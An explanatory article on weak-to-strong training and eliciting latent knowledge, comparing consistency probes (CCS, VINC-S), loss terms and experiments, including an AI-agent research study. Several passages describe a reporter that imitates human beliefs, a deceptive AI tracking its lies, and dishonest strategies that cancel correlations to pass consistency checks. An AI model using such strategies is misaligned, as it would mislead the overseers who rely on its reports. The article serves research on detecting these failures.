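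| Alice's dislike of companies | Almost half of CCS probes gave her answer | No clear effect, because probes did poorly with or without it | Accuracy stayed high |

A probe trained on golden labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the truth could still be read from the activations, but the unsupervised methods found a more prominent feature instead. On T5-11B, for example, every unsupervised method scored at about chance on the topic task, which the golden-label probe could solve. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which is further evidence that the consistency term contributes little.

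The experiments with Alice are weaker evidence that probes pick up beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may not represent her opinion, and could instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's sentence. In the company experiment, each contrast pair ended with what "Alice says", so her wrong answer was arguably the correct completion. That experiment comes closest to a supervisor with a systematic error, but the effect appeared in one of three models and with one of three methods.

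The researchers also reported all 50 runs. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as in the original procedure, might have removed some of the variation between probes. But the theorems give no reason to expect the truthful probes to have lower loss.

In a further test, the researchers used TruthfulQA without a distractor and compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to take questions literally and avoid popular myths. On Chinchilla, the instruction raised accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means, while the differences on the other two models were less systematic. A developer without golden labels could not tell which prompt had produced the more accurate probe.

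### Whether a model holds only a few truth-like features

Burns anticipated part of this problem in 2022 and thought it solvable. He argued that it usually helps a language model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would think it true, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asks. He therefore expected a model to represent only a handful of truth-like features consistently.

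If so, developers could list them. They would train one probe, then look for another with a low loss whose answers do not correlate with the first, and continue until they found no more. Burns expected the list to include the model's own view of what is true. If you show a very capable model a series of correct answers to questions that no human can answer, it should predict that the next answer will be correct too. To do that, it has to represent which answers are correct.

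The last step is to pick the right feature from the list. Burns guessed that this would take one to three bits, and even 1,024 candidates would need only ten bits. On questions too hard for any person, a feature that represents human opinion should be close to 50–50, while the model's own view should be confident. That difference would identify the model's view without golden labels. He also considered a feature for what a deceptive AI would say. If such an AI has to keep track of its lies, the features behind its answers should predict where it departs from the truth better than the features behind honest answers do.

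Most of this depends on the claim that there are few such features. Farquhar and colleagues reject that claim because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Using a linear probe does not necessarily keep the number of features small. If a model stores *d* unrelated facts in *d* separate coordinates, with +1 for each claim and −1 for its negation, a probe can give each coordinate a weight of +1 or −1, and all 2ᵈ combinations are perfectly consistent under negation. Real models probably store related facts together, which would leave fewer combinations, though possibly still too many to list.

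The experiments with Alice do not settle the dispute, because Burns made an exception for viewpoints mentioned in the prompt, and those prompts mentioned Alice's. But the same exception applies to weak-to-strong training. Every weak label gives the student information about what the supervisor thinks, so the student has good reason to represent the supervisor's viewpoint.

Burns's test for human opinion needs only some questions that people know they don't know the answer to, so it can work even if people are sure about whales. Once the test has identified the model's own view, developers can use that view on questions where people are confidently wrong. The test would fail if the list of features also included a confident false view, such as that of a sect that claims to answer every question, because that feature would not drop to 50–50 either.

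It would also fail if the model's own view were missing from the list. A model might know the relevant facts and still never compute whether a particular English sentence is true. Burns suspected that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a human would say is true. The good results for CCS don't rule that out, because people could answer the test questions. He estimated a 75–80% chance that future models would represent truth in a usable way, even if developers first had to adjust the prompt or the training.

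### Whether richer checks make honesty cheaper

Christiano and colleagues considered a different defence: making imitation harder. The human simulator in their diamond example handles one input at a time. If training also compares answers across many inputs, a simulator has to give consistent answers on all of them, since the developers could compare any of them.

One argument for consistency checks is an analogy with complexity theory. Someone with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers who cannot confer than by questioning one, because two liars would have to agree beforehand on a story that covers every possible question. Similarly, if enough of a model's answers are compared with each other, answering truthfully might take less computation than any other way of passing the checks.

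One of their examples shows how a comparison could catch a simulator whose answers each look reasonable. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault's AI stops him. Normally, there is a 1% chance that the AI stops him and a 1% chance that its actions corrupt the camera so that the diamond only appears safe. But repeated access to one location in memory helps to corrupt the camera, and when it occurs, the predictor's estimate of the chance of tampering rises to 49%. A person who notices the memory access doesn't see why it matters and still estimates the chance at 1%.

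The predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe in half of these cases. A human simulator takes this footage and reasons as the person would: either the AI stopped the robber or something corrupted the camera, and the two are equally likely. The reporters' answers, over many such cases, come out as follows:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
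| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator's answers almost never include both tampering and a safe diamond, because either one alone explains the footage. Developers could penalise this negative correlation without knowing whether the diamond was safe. The rules for negation and paraphrase would not detect it, because no single set of answers contains a contradiction.

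Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own proposal. They suspect that a false but consistent strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. For the correlation check, they describe a simulator that detects suspicious correlations in its own answers and adds opposite ones to cancel them. It could then appear more consistent on this check than the honest reporter.

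The key question is then how much computation the cheating takes. The naive method runs the full predictor many times to find out where the person's beliefs are wrong. Using a model of intermediate size takes less computation. If the person's model of the world has size *N* and the predictor's has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* may find many of the person's errors with very little computation. Translating honestly from the predictor could take far more.

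However, a model of size 2*N* can only find errors it has learned to recognize. It may have learned about memory access but not about some more obscure way to corrupt a camera, and a check on that case would still expose the simulator. Christiano and colleagues call their own counterargument far from watertight, and think some check may exist that gives honest answers a large computational advantage. Such a check would have to be much more demanding than the rules researchers usually write as losses, because a student can satisfy all of those rules on questions about whales by applying one short false belief.

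The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another way for a reporter to be coherent without being truthful. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since an honest reporter should depend on that state. A dishonest reporter could meet this test by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the footage, then answering every question as if that world were real. Its answers about a given input would be perfectly consistent. The correlation check could still catch this reporter, because the reporter chooses among worlds according to the human simulator's probabilities.

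In their report, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator's answers fit together because they reflect relationships that already exist inside the predictor, whereas a simulator's answers fit together because it searched for a consistent story. They admit that they can't yet define a "reason" for consistency precisely. Their idea also requires evidence from inside the model, in addition to checking the answers against each other.

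### When the rules correct a supervisor

The whale claims show which mistakes the rules correct. Suppose a supervisor labels three of the claims correctly but also labels as true the claim that whales have gills. These labels break the rule that no animal with gills suckles its young. Changing one label makes all the labels correct, while reaching the myth would take three changes, so the smallest repair is the right one.

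A supervisor who believes the myth but has seen a whale feeding its calf also gives contradictory labels. The smallest repair now removes the supervisor's only correct label and leaves the myth. A person could still investigate the contradiction, but the rules don't identify which labels are wrong. If all four of the supervisor's labels follow the myth, there is no contradiction to investigate.

A pretrained student brings some knowledge of its own, and linking rules can combine it. Suppose that before seeing any labels, the student gives the true answer to the four claims probabilities of 0.45, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, in the order of the table. It leans slightly towards calling whales fish. Only two labellings obey the rules, so multiply the probabilities for each:

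- truth: 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.194
- myth: 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0044

The truth is now ahead by 44 to 1, and consistency has corrected the student's mistake about fish.

The student then receives four labels that match the myth, from a supervisor who is right 80% of the time. If the student treats them as independent evidence, each label favours the myth by 4 to 1. Together they favour it by 256 to 1, and the final odds are about 6 to 1 for the myth. If the student instead treats all four as the result of one belief, they count only once, and the final odds are 11 to 1 for the truth.

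The second calculation is the right one for a systematic error, but no one can tell from the labels alone that they share a source, because four independent judgments could have produced the same labels. Deciding how much weight to give them requires evidence from outside the labels and the rules, such as a golden label on a single claim. One reliable observation of a whale feeding its calf would settle all four labels.

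## Adding consistency terms to weak-label training

A developer with no golden label for the whale claims still has the supervisor's labels, the rules that connect the claims, and whatever the student learned in pretraining. The obvious way to use all of these is to add the consistency penalties to the ordinary training loss. For a claim *x*, let *w* be the weak label, meaning the probability of "true" that the supervisor gave:

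label loss = −*w* ln *p*(*x*) − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *p*(*x*))

total loss = label loss + λ₁ × negation penalty + λ₂ × paraphrase penalty + λ₃ × confidence penalty

Each penalty can be the squared formula for its rule, with its own weight λ.

### A right answer against a wrong label

Suppose the supervisor labels "Whales are fish" as certainly true (*w* = 1), while the student gives the claim a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.8. The student is right and only slightly inconsistent. The table compares the student's current answers with two consistent pairs, one right and one wrong.

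| *p*(claim), *p*(negation) | Label loss | Negation penalty | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.8 (now) | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1, 0.9 (right) | 2.30 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.1 (wrong) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.01 |

The negation penalty is only 0.01 for the student's current answers and 0 for the flipped answers. The confidence penalty doesn't distinguish the right pair from the wrong pair either. Only the label loss does, and it is lower for the wrong pair.

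Raising λ₁ doesn't help, because training ends with *p*(claim) near 1 and *p*(negation) near 0 for any λ₁. A large enough λ₁ would at first hold *p*(claim) down, since the two probabilities sum to more than 1 and the penalty lowers both. Once they sum to 1, the penalty no longer affects which is higher. The label then raises *p*(claim), and the penalty lowers *p*(negation) to match. Without the consistency term, the student might have kept its right answer to the negation, so the term has spread the supervisor's mistake to a claim that the supervisor never labelled.

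To protect the right answer, a developer could freeze the student's original probability for the negation, 0.8, and penalise the squared distance between *p*(claim) and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a weight of 1 on this penalty, the total loss is lowest at *p*(claim) = 0.81, so the student still adopts the wrong label. With a weight of 5, it is lowest at 0.43, and the student still rejects the claim. The penalty protects the answer by keeping the student close to its prior, the prediction it made before training on the labels. If the student had been wrong and the label right, the same penalty would have blocked the correction.

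Labels on linked claims can also correct the mistake if most of them are right, as in the earlier case where the supervisor was wrong only about gills.

### Pooling labels across wordings

Paraphrases are the simplest kind of linked claim. Suppose the supervisor labels three wordings of one claim "true", "true" and "false", and λ₂ is large enough to make the student assign all three the same probability of being true. The label loss is lowest when that probability equals the average of the labels, 0.67, so the student's answer matches the majority label.

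How often the majority is right depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Take a supervisor who mislabels 20% of wordings. If the errors are all scattered and independent, the majority of three is wrong when exactly two labels are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If half of the errors are systematic, the supervisor is wrong about 10% of questions however they are worded, and it mislabels one in nine wordings of the remaining questions. The majority vote is wrong on all of the first group and 3.4% of the second, or 13.1% of questions overall. If all of the errors are systematic, voting does not change the error rate.

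| Wordings labelled | All errors scattered | Half systematic | All systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 20% |

With more wordings, the error rate in the middle column falls toward 10% but never below it. A developer can partly tell which column applies by measuring how often two wordings of a question get different labels. This would happen 32% of the time in the first column, 18% in the second and 0% in the third. But a supervisor who is always right would also score 0%, so this rate measures only scattered errors, not systematic ones.

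The calculation also assumes that the supervisor labels each wording separately. If it labels only the original, the paraphrase term just copies that label to the other wordings, as the negation term did with the whale claim, and the error rate stays at 20%. This may help explain a result from 2023, when Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase each input and added a loss that made its predictions for the two versions agree. They found no improvement on the language datasets they tried. As they describe it, the loss compared two of the student's answers and used no second label from the supervisor. They also warn that they did not tune every method carefully, so a better version might still help.

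### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Even without extra labels for each wording, a training set may contain similar questions that the supervisor labelled correctly. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, these similar questions let a student correct its supervisor's mistakes.

Their theory gives every input a *neighbourhood* of similar inputs, such as its fluent paraphrases. A student is *robust* at an input if it gives the same answer throughout that input's neighbourhood. Among inputs that share one true answer, an input is good if its weak label is right and bad if the label is wrong. If the student is right and robust on a good input, it is also right on that input's bad neighbours, so it disagrees with their labels. To copy those wrong labels and stay robust, it would have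 to change its answer on the good input too, which would raise its label loss there.

This works only if enough bad inputs have good neighbours. Lang and colleagues call the requirement *expansion* and measure it with a number *c*. Take any sufficiently large set of good inputs on which some possible student is right and robust. If the set makes up a share *s* of all the good inputs, its neighbours must make up more than *c* × *s* of the bad ones. With α as the share of wrong labels, which has to be below one half, the student's error rate on the true answers is then at most:

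disagreement with weak labels + α(1 − 1.5*c*) + (2α / (1 − 2α)) × share of inputs where the student is not robust

The bound applies to students that are robust on most inputs and fit the weak labels reasonably well. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, and a fully robust student disagrees with 18% of all the labels. If *c* is 0.8, the student's true error is at most 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.14, so it must be more accurate than its supervisor. If *c* is 0.3, the limit is 0.29, which is above the supervisor's error of 0.2. The bound guarantees that this student is more accurate than its supervisor only when *c* is greater than 0.6.

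For systematic errors, *c* can be zero. If the supervisor labels every paraphrase of "Whales are fish" as true, none of these bad inputs has a good neighbour. The bound then becomes the disagreement plus α, which holds for any student by simple arithmetic. The theorem allows any definition of neighbourhood, so a wider one might help. If the student represents whales and dolphins as similar, and the supervisor labels "Dolphins are fish" as false, then claims about dolphins could be the good neighbours.

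Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude supervisor. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 supplied the neighbours. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

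| True sentiment | Measured *c* | Wrong weak labels | Upper bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

On negative reviews, expansion was high and the student's predictions had less than half as many errors as the labels. On positive reviews, where the bound had not predicted an improvement, the student did slightly worse than the labels. These results cover only one dataset and one kind of student, but the theory is more useful if it can predict failure as well as explain success.

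The researchers call this correction of wrong labels *pseudolabel correction*. They also analyse *coverage expansion*, in which the student does well on inputs that the supervisor did not label. The student misclassified 16% of the unlabelled negative reviews and 29% of the unlabelled positive ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For coverage expansion, the theorem requires unlabelled inputs to have both correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours, in roughly the right proportions.

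A student's representation matters as much as the data. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the supervisor exactly and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word. SentenceBERT made it harder to rely on those two words alone, because it gives reviews with similar meanings similar representations.

In their conclusion, Lang and colleagues suggest choosing a neighbourhood that expands, then training a student to fit the weak labels while staying as robust as possible within that neighbourhood. This is weak-label training plus a paraphrase term, but they did not test it as a training method. A developer also can't easily find out beforehand whether the neighbourhood expands, because measuring *c* requires knowing which labels are wrong. Even with golden labels, the researchers had to approximate *c* by training students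 on many random samples and taking the lowest value they found.

### Letting the student overrule the label

The most successful added term in Burns and colleagues' experiments used no linked claims at all. Their *auxiliary confidence loss* trains the student partly on the weak label and partly on its own current answer, rounded to true or false:

loss = (1 − *a*) × CE(*p*, *w*) + *a* × CE(*p*, *h*)

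CE(*p*, *w*) is the cross-entropy between the student's probability *p* and the weak label *w*. The rounded answer *h* is 1 if *p* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The formula is equivalent to training on the target (1 − *a*)*w* + *ah*. In the whale example, *w* is 1 and the student's 0.3 rounds to 0. With *a* = 0.75, the target is 0.25, so training moves the student only slightly, from 0.3 towards 0.25, whereas training on the weak label alone would pull it towards 1.

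Unlike the negation penalty, the confidence loss takes the student's prior into account. The target would still be 0.25 if the label were right and the student wrong, so the loss helps only when the student tends to be right where it disagrees with its supervisor.

Two details of the method limit the risk. The weight *a* starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student can first learn the task from the labels. The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "true", which stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example. This relies on the datasets being balanced, as the team had made them. The moving threshold made little difference for most models and datasets, but it improved the results significantly in a few settings.

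In 2023 experiments, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also made the students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it could lower accuracy on datasets where larger models did worse even with ground-truth labels.

The team also tried a loss whose target was the product of the supervisor's and student's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the supervisor gives a claim 0.8 and the student gives it 0.3, the target is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63, which still favors the supervisor's answer. Multiplying the probabilities is how one would combine two independent pieces of evidence. This loss beat plain training on two language tasks but did worse than the confidence loss, possibly because the product uses the supervisor's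 confidence as given, while the confidence loss can discount it.

EleutherAI later tried the confidence loss on open models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Students trained with plain cross-entropy outperformed their supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room to compare them. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 on a one-sided t-test). This is consistent with the 2023 result, where the loss also made little difference for models of roughly these sizes.

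Other ways of leaning on the student's prior did no better:

- Training a fresh copy of Llama on the first student's answers, and then repeating the process, gave no consistent gain.
- Training only on the examples that the student was unsure about was not convincingly better than plain training.
- Fitting small probes to Llama's activations, then using them to relabel the data or to drop the 10% of labels they disagreed with most, usually did worse than plain training.

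EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. None of these experiments included a negation or paraphrase term, so they show only that the student's prior was hard to exploit further at this scale. More tuning may not help much. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising earlier methods, before AI agents were given the problem, and recovered 23% of the gap with a 4-billion-parameter student.

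### How much to take from the labels

All of these losses use each label as evidence about its own claim, so each wrong label pushes the student in the wrong direction on at least one claim. Weak labels can also serve purposes that require less accuracy, where most of their errors do no harm.

The least demanding use of weak labels is to fix a probe's sign. Suppose a consistency-trained probe separates true claims from false ones with 90% accuracy, but nobody knows which side is true. A supervisor with 60% accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the probe's, will agree with the correctly oriented probe on 58% of claims (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). With 100 labels, the majority picks the right orientation about 94% of the time, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to. It doesn't matter whether the supervisor would repeat its mistakes in other wordings, because the developer uses the labels only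 to choose the orientation.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and predictable from each other. A similar search could start from the weak labels and then replace them. However, it risks stopping at the nearest consistent set, which would be the whale myth if the supervisor already believes most of it.

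A third use of weak labels is to indicate which of the student's many concepts the developer wants, leaving the student to supply the answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows why it can be better to use weak labels only for this purpose. The paper models a pretrained student as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and assumes that the ideal fine-tuned model contains the same concepts in different proportions. The supervisor demonstrates the right mixture but adds its own biases.

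Under these assumptions, they prove that two common methods retain some error even with unlimited data. Training directly on weak labels passes on the supervisor's biases. In *label refinement*, the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples and writes new labels, which become the training data. If the examples lead it to the intended persona 90% of the time, 10% of its new labels come from the wrong persona, and generating more labels does not reduce that share.

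They also describe a procedure that does converge on the right answer. It identifies the separate concepts from the strong model's outputs, then uses the weak labels only to estimate how much of each concept the developer wants. The researchers call it idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test, they taught GPT-4o-mini a persona, with smaller models as supervisors. Training on the weak data made its answers less accurate, while refinement kept the accuracy but taught the persona incompletely. The new procedure clustered GPT-4o-mini's outputs and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak data, which taught the persona and kept the accuracy.

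The proof assumes that the supervisor's version of each concept is closer to the matching concept than to any other. This assumption fails if the student represents "what this supervisor believes" as a separate concept, because the weak labels match that concept better than they match the truth. Using the labels to identify the truth would then select imitation of the supervisor instead.

EleutherAI's VINC-S, the successor to CCS, lets a developer mix several of these jobs. It looks for a direction *v* in the model's activations and scores each statement by how far its activations lie along it. The chosen direction, which has length 1, maximises:

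*v*ᵀ(*k*₁*C* + *k*₂*P* + *k*₃*N* + *k*₄*S*)*v*

Each matrix rewards one property, and the *k*s are their weights:

- ***C* (confidence):** scores differ widely between claims.
- ***P* (paraphrase):** scores differ little between wordings of one claim.
- ***N* (negation):** a claim's score is high when its negation's score is low.
- ***S* (supervision):** claims labelled true score differently, on average, from claims labelled false.

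The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, which a computer can find directly. Labels then also fix the sign.

The same algebra changes how one should read the earlier result that PCA, with no consistency loss, came within about a point of CCS. PCA maximises the variance of the difference between a claim's score *A* and its negation's score *B*, and

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

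This is larger when *A* and *B* move in opposite directions, so PCA on contrast pairs already rewards a form of negation consistency. The two methods' similar accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that consistency contributes nothing.

Direct tests of the negation term were discouraging all the same. EleutherAI used a benchmark from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, who fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. EleutherAI trained its probes on easier questions in prompts that mention "Alice", where the models answer truthfully, and tested them on harder questions with Bob. The scores are the probability that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, averaged over all layers, so 0.5 is chance:

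| Terms used | Score |
|---|---|
| Best settings, all with the confidence term and without negation | 0.648 |
| Labels only | 0.630 |
| Confidence and negation, equally weighted (equivalent to PCA) | 0.611 |

The negation term lowered the average score across layers. Paraphrase consistency may have helped slightly, and labels alone did nearly as well as the best mixture. The gap of 0.018 between them probably overstates the mixture's advantage, because EleutherAI identified the best settings from the test scores. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The probes also received activations of a kind the models had not produced in fine-tuning, which may have hurt every method. The best probe in Mallen and colleagues' own tests was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which learns from labels.

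Consistency terms added little in these tests, even though the labels were good. The labels came from a trusted set, so the tests don't show how VINC-S would perform on labels that contain a supervisor's mistakes.

### Choosing the weights without golden labels

The obvious ways for a developer to set each λ are biased. One is to hold out some weak labels and keep the student that predicts them best. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, a student that copies it perfectly agrees with all of the held-out labels, while a student that is 90% accurate and makes unrelated errors agrees with only 74% of them (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). This method would therefore tend to set the consistency and confidence weights too low. Keeping the most consistent student has the opposite bias, since a larger λ usually makes the answers more consistent whether or not they are true.

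Burns and colleagues chose their settings on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, then applied them to the rest and to the full GPT-4. This is reasonable, but it relies on golden labels for the tuning datasets, and the settings carry over only if the supervisor makes similar kinds of mistakes on the new tasks. Loss weights that suit scattered errors in sentiment labels may be wrong for systematic errors in judging code.

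On the language tasks, they stopped training when the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels was highest, which left PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best golden-label accuracy. For large gaps between supervisor and student, the shortfall was about 15 points with plain training and only 5 with the confidence loss. A loss that discourages the student from imitating its supervisor therefore also reduces the drop in PGR from a badly chosen stopping point.

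EleutherAI concluded from the variation between its datasets that developers need a validation set more reliable than ordinary human supervision. That set may have to be fairly large, because with 100 golden labels the standard error on an accuracy of 80% is 4 points, as large as many of the gains from these methods. Reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600 labels.

Determining which of two students is more accurate requires golden labels only for the questions they answer differently. If they differ on 60 of 1,000 questions, golden labels for those 60 are enough to determine which student is more accurate on all 1,000.

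## Experiments that combined weak supervision with consistency

In the largest experiment to combine weak labels with consistency, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher study, Wen and colleagues asked a team of AI agents to research weak-to-strong training. The agents devised methods, trained students and submitted the students' predictions to a server, which scored every attempt against golden labels and returned a PGR. The agents therefore did not have to choose settings without golden labels.

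### Nine agents and a test score

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both open models. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, the kind of task on which plain fine-tuning gave its worst results in 2023. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used held-out examples from both datasets, plus comparisons from two other benchmarks to see whether the student's judgement generalized.

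The human baseline of 0.23 was the best result from four hand-tuned methods:

- training on all the weak labels
- training on only the confident weak labels
- an unsupervised method based on the student's answers before any fine-tuning
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and they shared code and findings. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, meaning the student it trained was almost as accurate as one trained on golden labels. Anthropic reports that agents without separate suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a best PGR a little under three times the human baseline.

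Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, though not the one that scored 0.97:

| Method | PGR | Where consistency comes in |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Probe, training data, search and final answers |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Agreement between prompts, as a sign of reliability |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Agreement between the weak labels of similar examples |
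| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Nowhere |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Training data shows each pair of replies in both orders |

### A search that rewards order symmetry

The method that scored 0.93 combines weak labels with contrast-consistent search (CCS). Here, each contrast pair is a single comparison of two replies, shown in both orders.

1. **Train a probe.** Run every contrast pair through the student before fine-tuning, train a CCS probe on each layer's activations, and keep the layer with the lowest loss.
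2. **Set the sign.** Orient the probe so that it agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
3. **Resample the data.** Give each example a weight and draw a new training set in proportion to the weights. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number ε.
4. **Warm up the student.** Fine-tune it for one pass on the new set, with the weak labels as targets and each comparison in both orders.
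5. **Search for symmetry.** Adjust the student's weights to make its predictions on unlabelled examples more confident and more consistent between orders.
6. **Combine several students.** Repeat this with 16 random seeds and average each student's answers over the two orders. Then average the students, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The resampling in step 3 can remove many wrong labels, but it keeps those where the supervisor and the probe make the same mistake. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of comparisons and the probe on 80%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 62% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and are right on 90% of those. If all of the probe's errors fall on comparisons that the supervisor also gets wrong, they agree on 90% of comparisons and are right on 78% of those.

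Step 5 uses no labels. Let *p*₁ be the student's probability that the first reply is better in the original order, and *p*₂ its probability that the first reply is better after the two have swapped places. The search tries to raise the average of:

fitness = (1 − |*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)|) × |2*p*₁ − 1|

The first factor measures symmetry and the second measures confidence.

| *p*₁, *p*₂ | Symmetry | Confidence | Fitness |
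|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A student that favours whichever reply comes first, as in the second row, scores poorly. The score multiplies confidence by symmetry, so a student with no confidence scores zero even if it is perfectly symmetric.

The search uses an *evolution strategy*. It adds a small random change to the student's trainable weights and measures the average fitness on 200 random training examples, then subtracts the same change and measures again. If adding gives 0.70 and subtracting gives 0.66, it moves the weights slightly in the direction of the addition. Repeating this many times raises the fitness without computing gradients.

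As with the negation penalty, reversing the student's preference leaves the fitness unchanged, which is why the first and last rows of the table match. Which option the student prefers in each comparison therefore depends mainly on what it learned before and during the warm-up, including any systematic errors.

### Rewriting labels and dropping them

The agents' EM posterior method corrects the weak labels instead of filtering them. It estimates how reliable each label is and weighs the label against the student's prior.

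Before any fine-tuning, the method has the student choose between the two replies under several prompts and in both orders. Three prompts give six values of log *p*(A) − log *p*(B), called *margins*, which the method uses to compute the student's prior. It then fits a model that estimates the supervisor's error rates for each example from the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the student and supervisor agree. The method uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the supervisor's label.

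Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A. A reliable supervisor might do so 90% of the time when A is better and 20% of the time when B is better, and an unreliable one 60% and 50% of the time. The corrected probability that A is better is then:

| Student's prior for A | Reliable supervisor | Unreliable supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The student trains on these corrected labels. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and repeats the correction and training once more. It is named after *expectation–maximisation*, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values (here, the true labels) and refitting the model that depends on them.

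Consistency has a smaller role here than in the 0.93 method. If the student changes its answer with the prompt or the order, the margins vary more. The method can use this variation to determine how much to rely on the label, but it doesn't penalise the student for the inconsistency. As the bottom row of the table shows, the risk is that the correction makes the wrong label more confident if the student and the supervisor share a mistake about A.

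Overlap Density leaves the labels as they are and drops half of the examples. It represents each comparison by the student's activations before fine-tuning, and scores it on four things:

- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, predicts its weak label
- how many of its nearest neighbours have the same weak label
- how close those neighbours are
- whether the supervisor is moderately confident, ideally at about 89%

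The method then fine-tunes the student on the top-scoring half, balanced between the two answers.

The second score uses an idea similar to the theory in which correctly labelled neighbours help a student overcome a wrong label. If nine of a comparison's ten neighbours have the opposite label, its label is probably a scattered error, and the method is likely to drop it. A systematic error scores well on the first two scores because a classifier can predict it and its neighbours share it. The PGR of 0.75 therefore suggests that many of this supervisor's mistakes looked scattered to the student, or at least that its systematic mistakes did limited harm.

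### How much of the gain came from consistency

The 0.93 method applies a consistency rule in the probe's loss, in the warm-up on both orders, in the fitness and in the final averaging. Wen and colleagues say that the agents usually ran extensive ablations (tests with one component removed), so most useless components were gone by the end. It is therefore plausible that each use of the rule helped, but they do not report how the method scores with any one of them removed.

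The closest thing to a comparison is MDL Curriculum, which uses no consistency rule. It trains the student for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all the examples at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68. If that is a fair baseline, the extra components of the method that scored 0.93 account for at most 0.25 of its PGR, and some of this probably comes from averaging 16 students.

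Training on confident weak labels, one of the four hand-tuned methods in the human baseline, is similar to MDL Curriculum, but none of the four scored above 0.23. Either MDL Curriculum's second phase of training matters a great deal, or much of its improvement over the baseline came from tuning against the test score.

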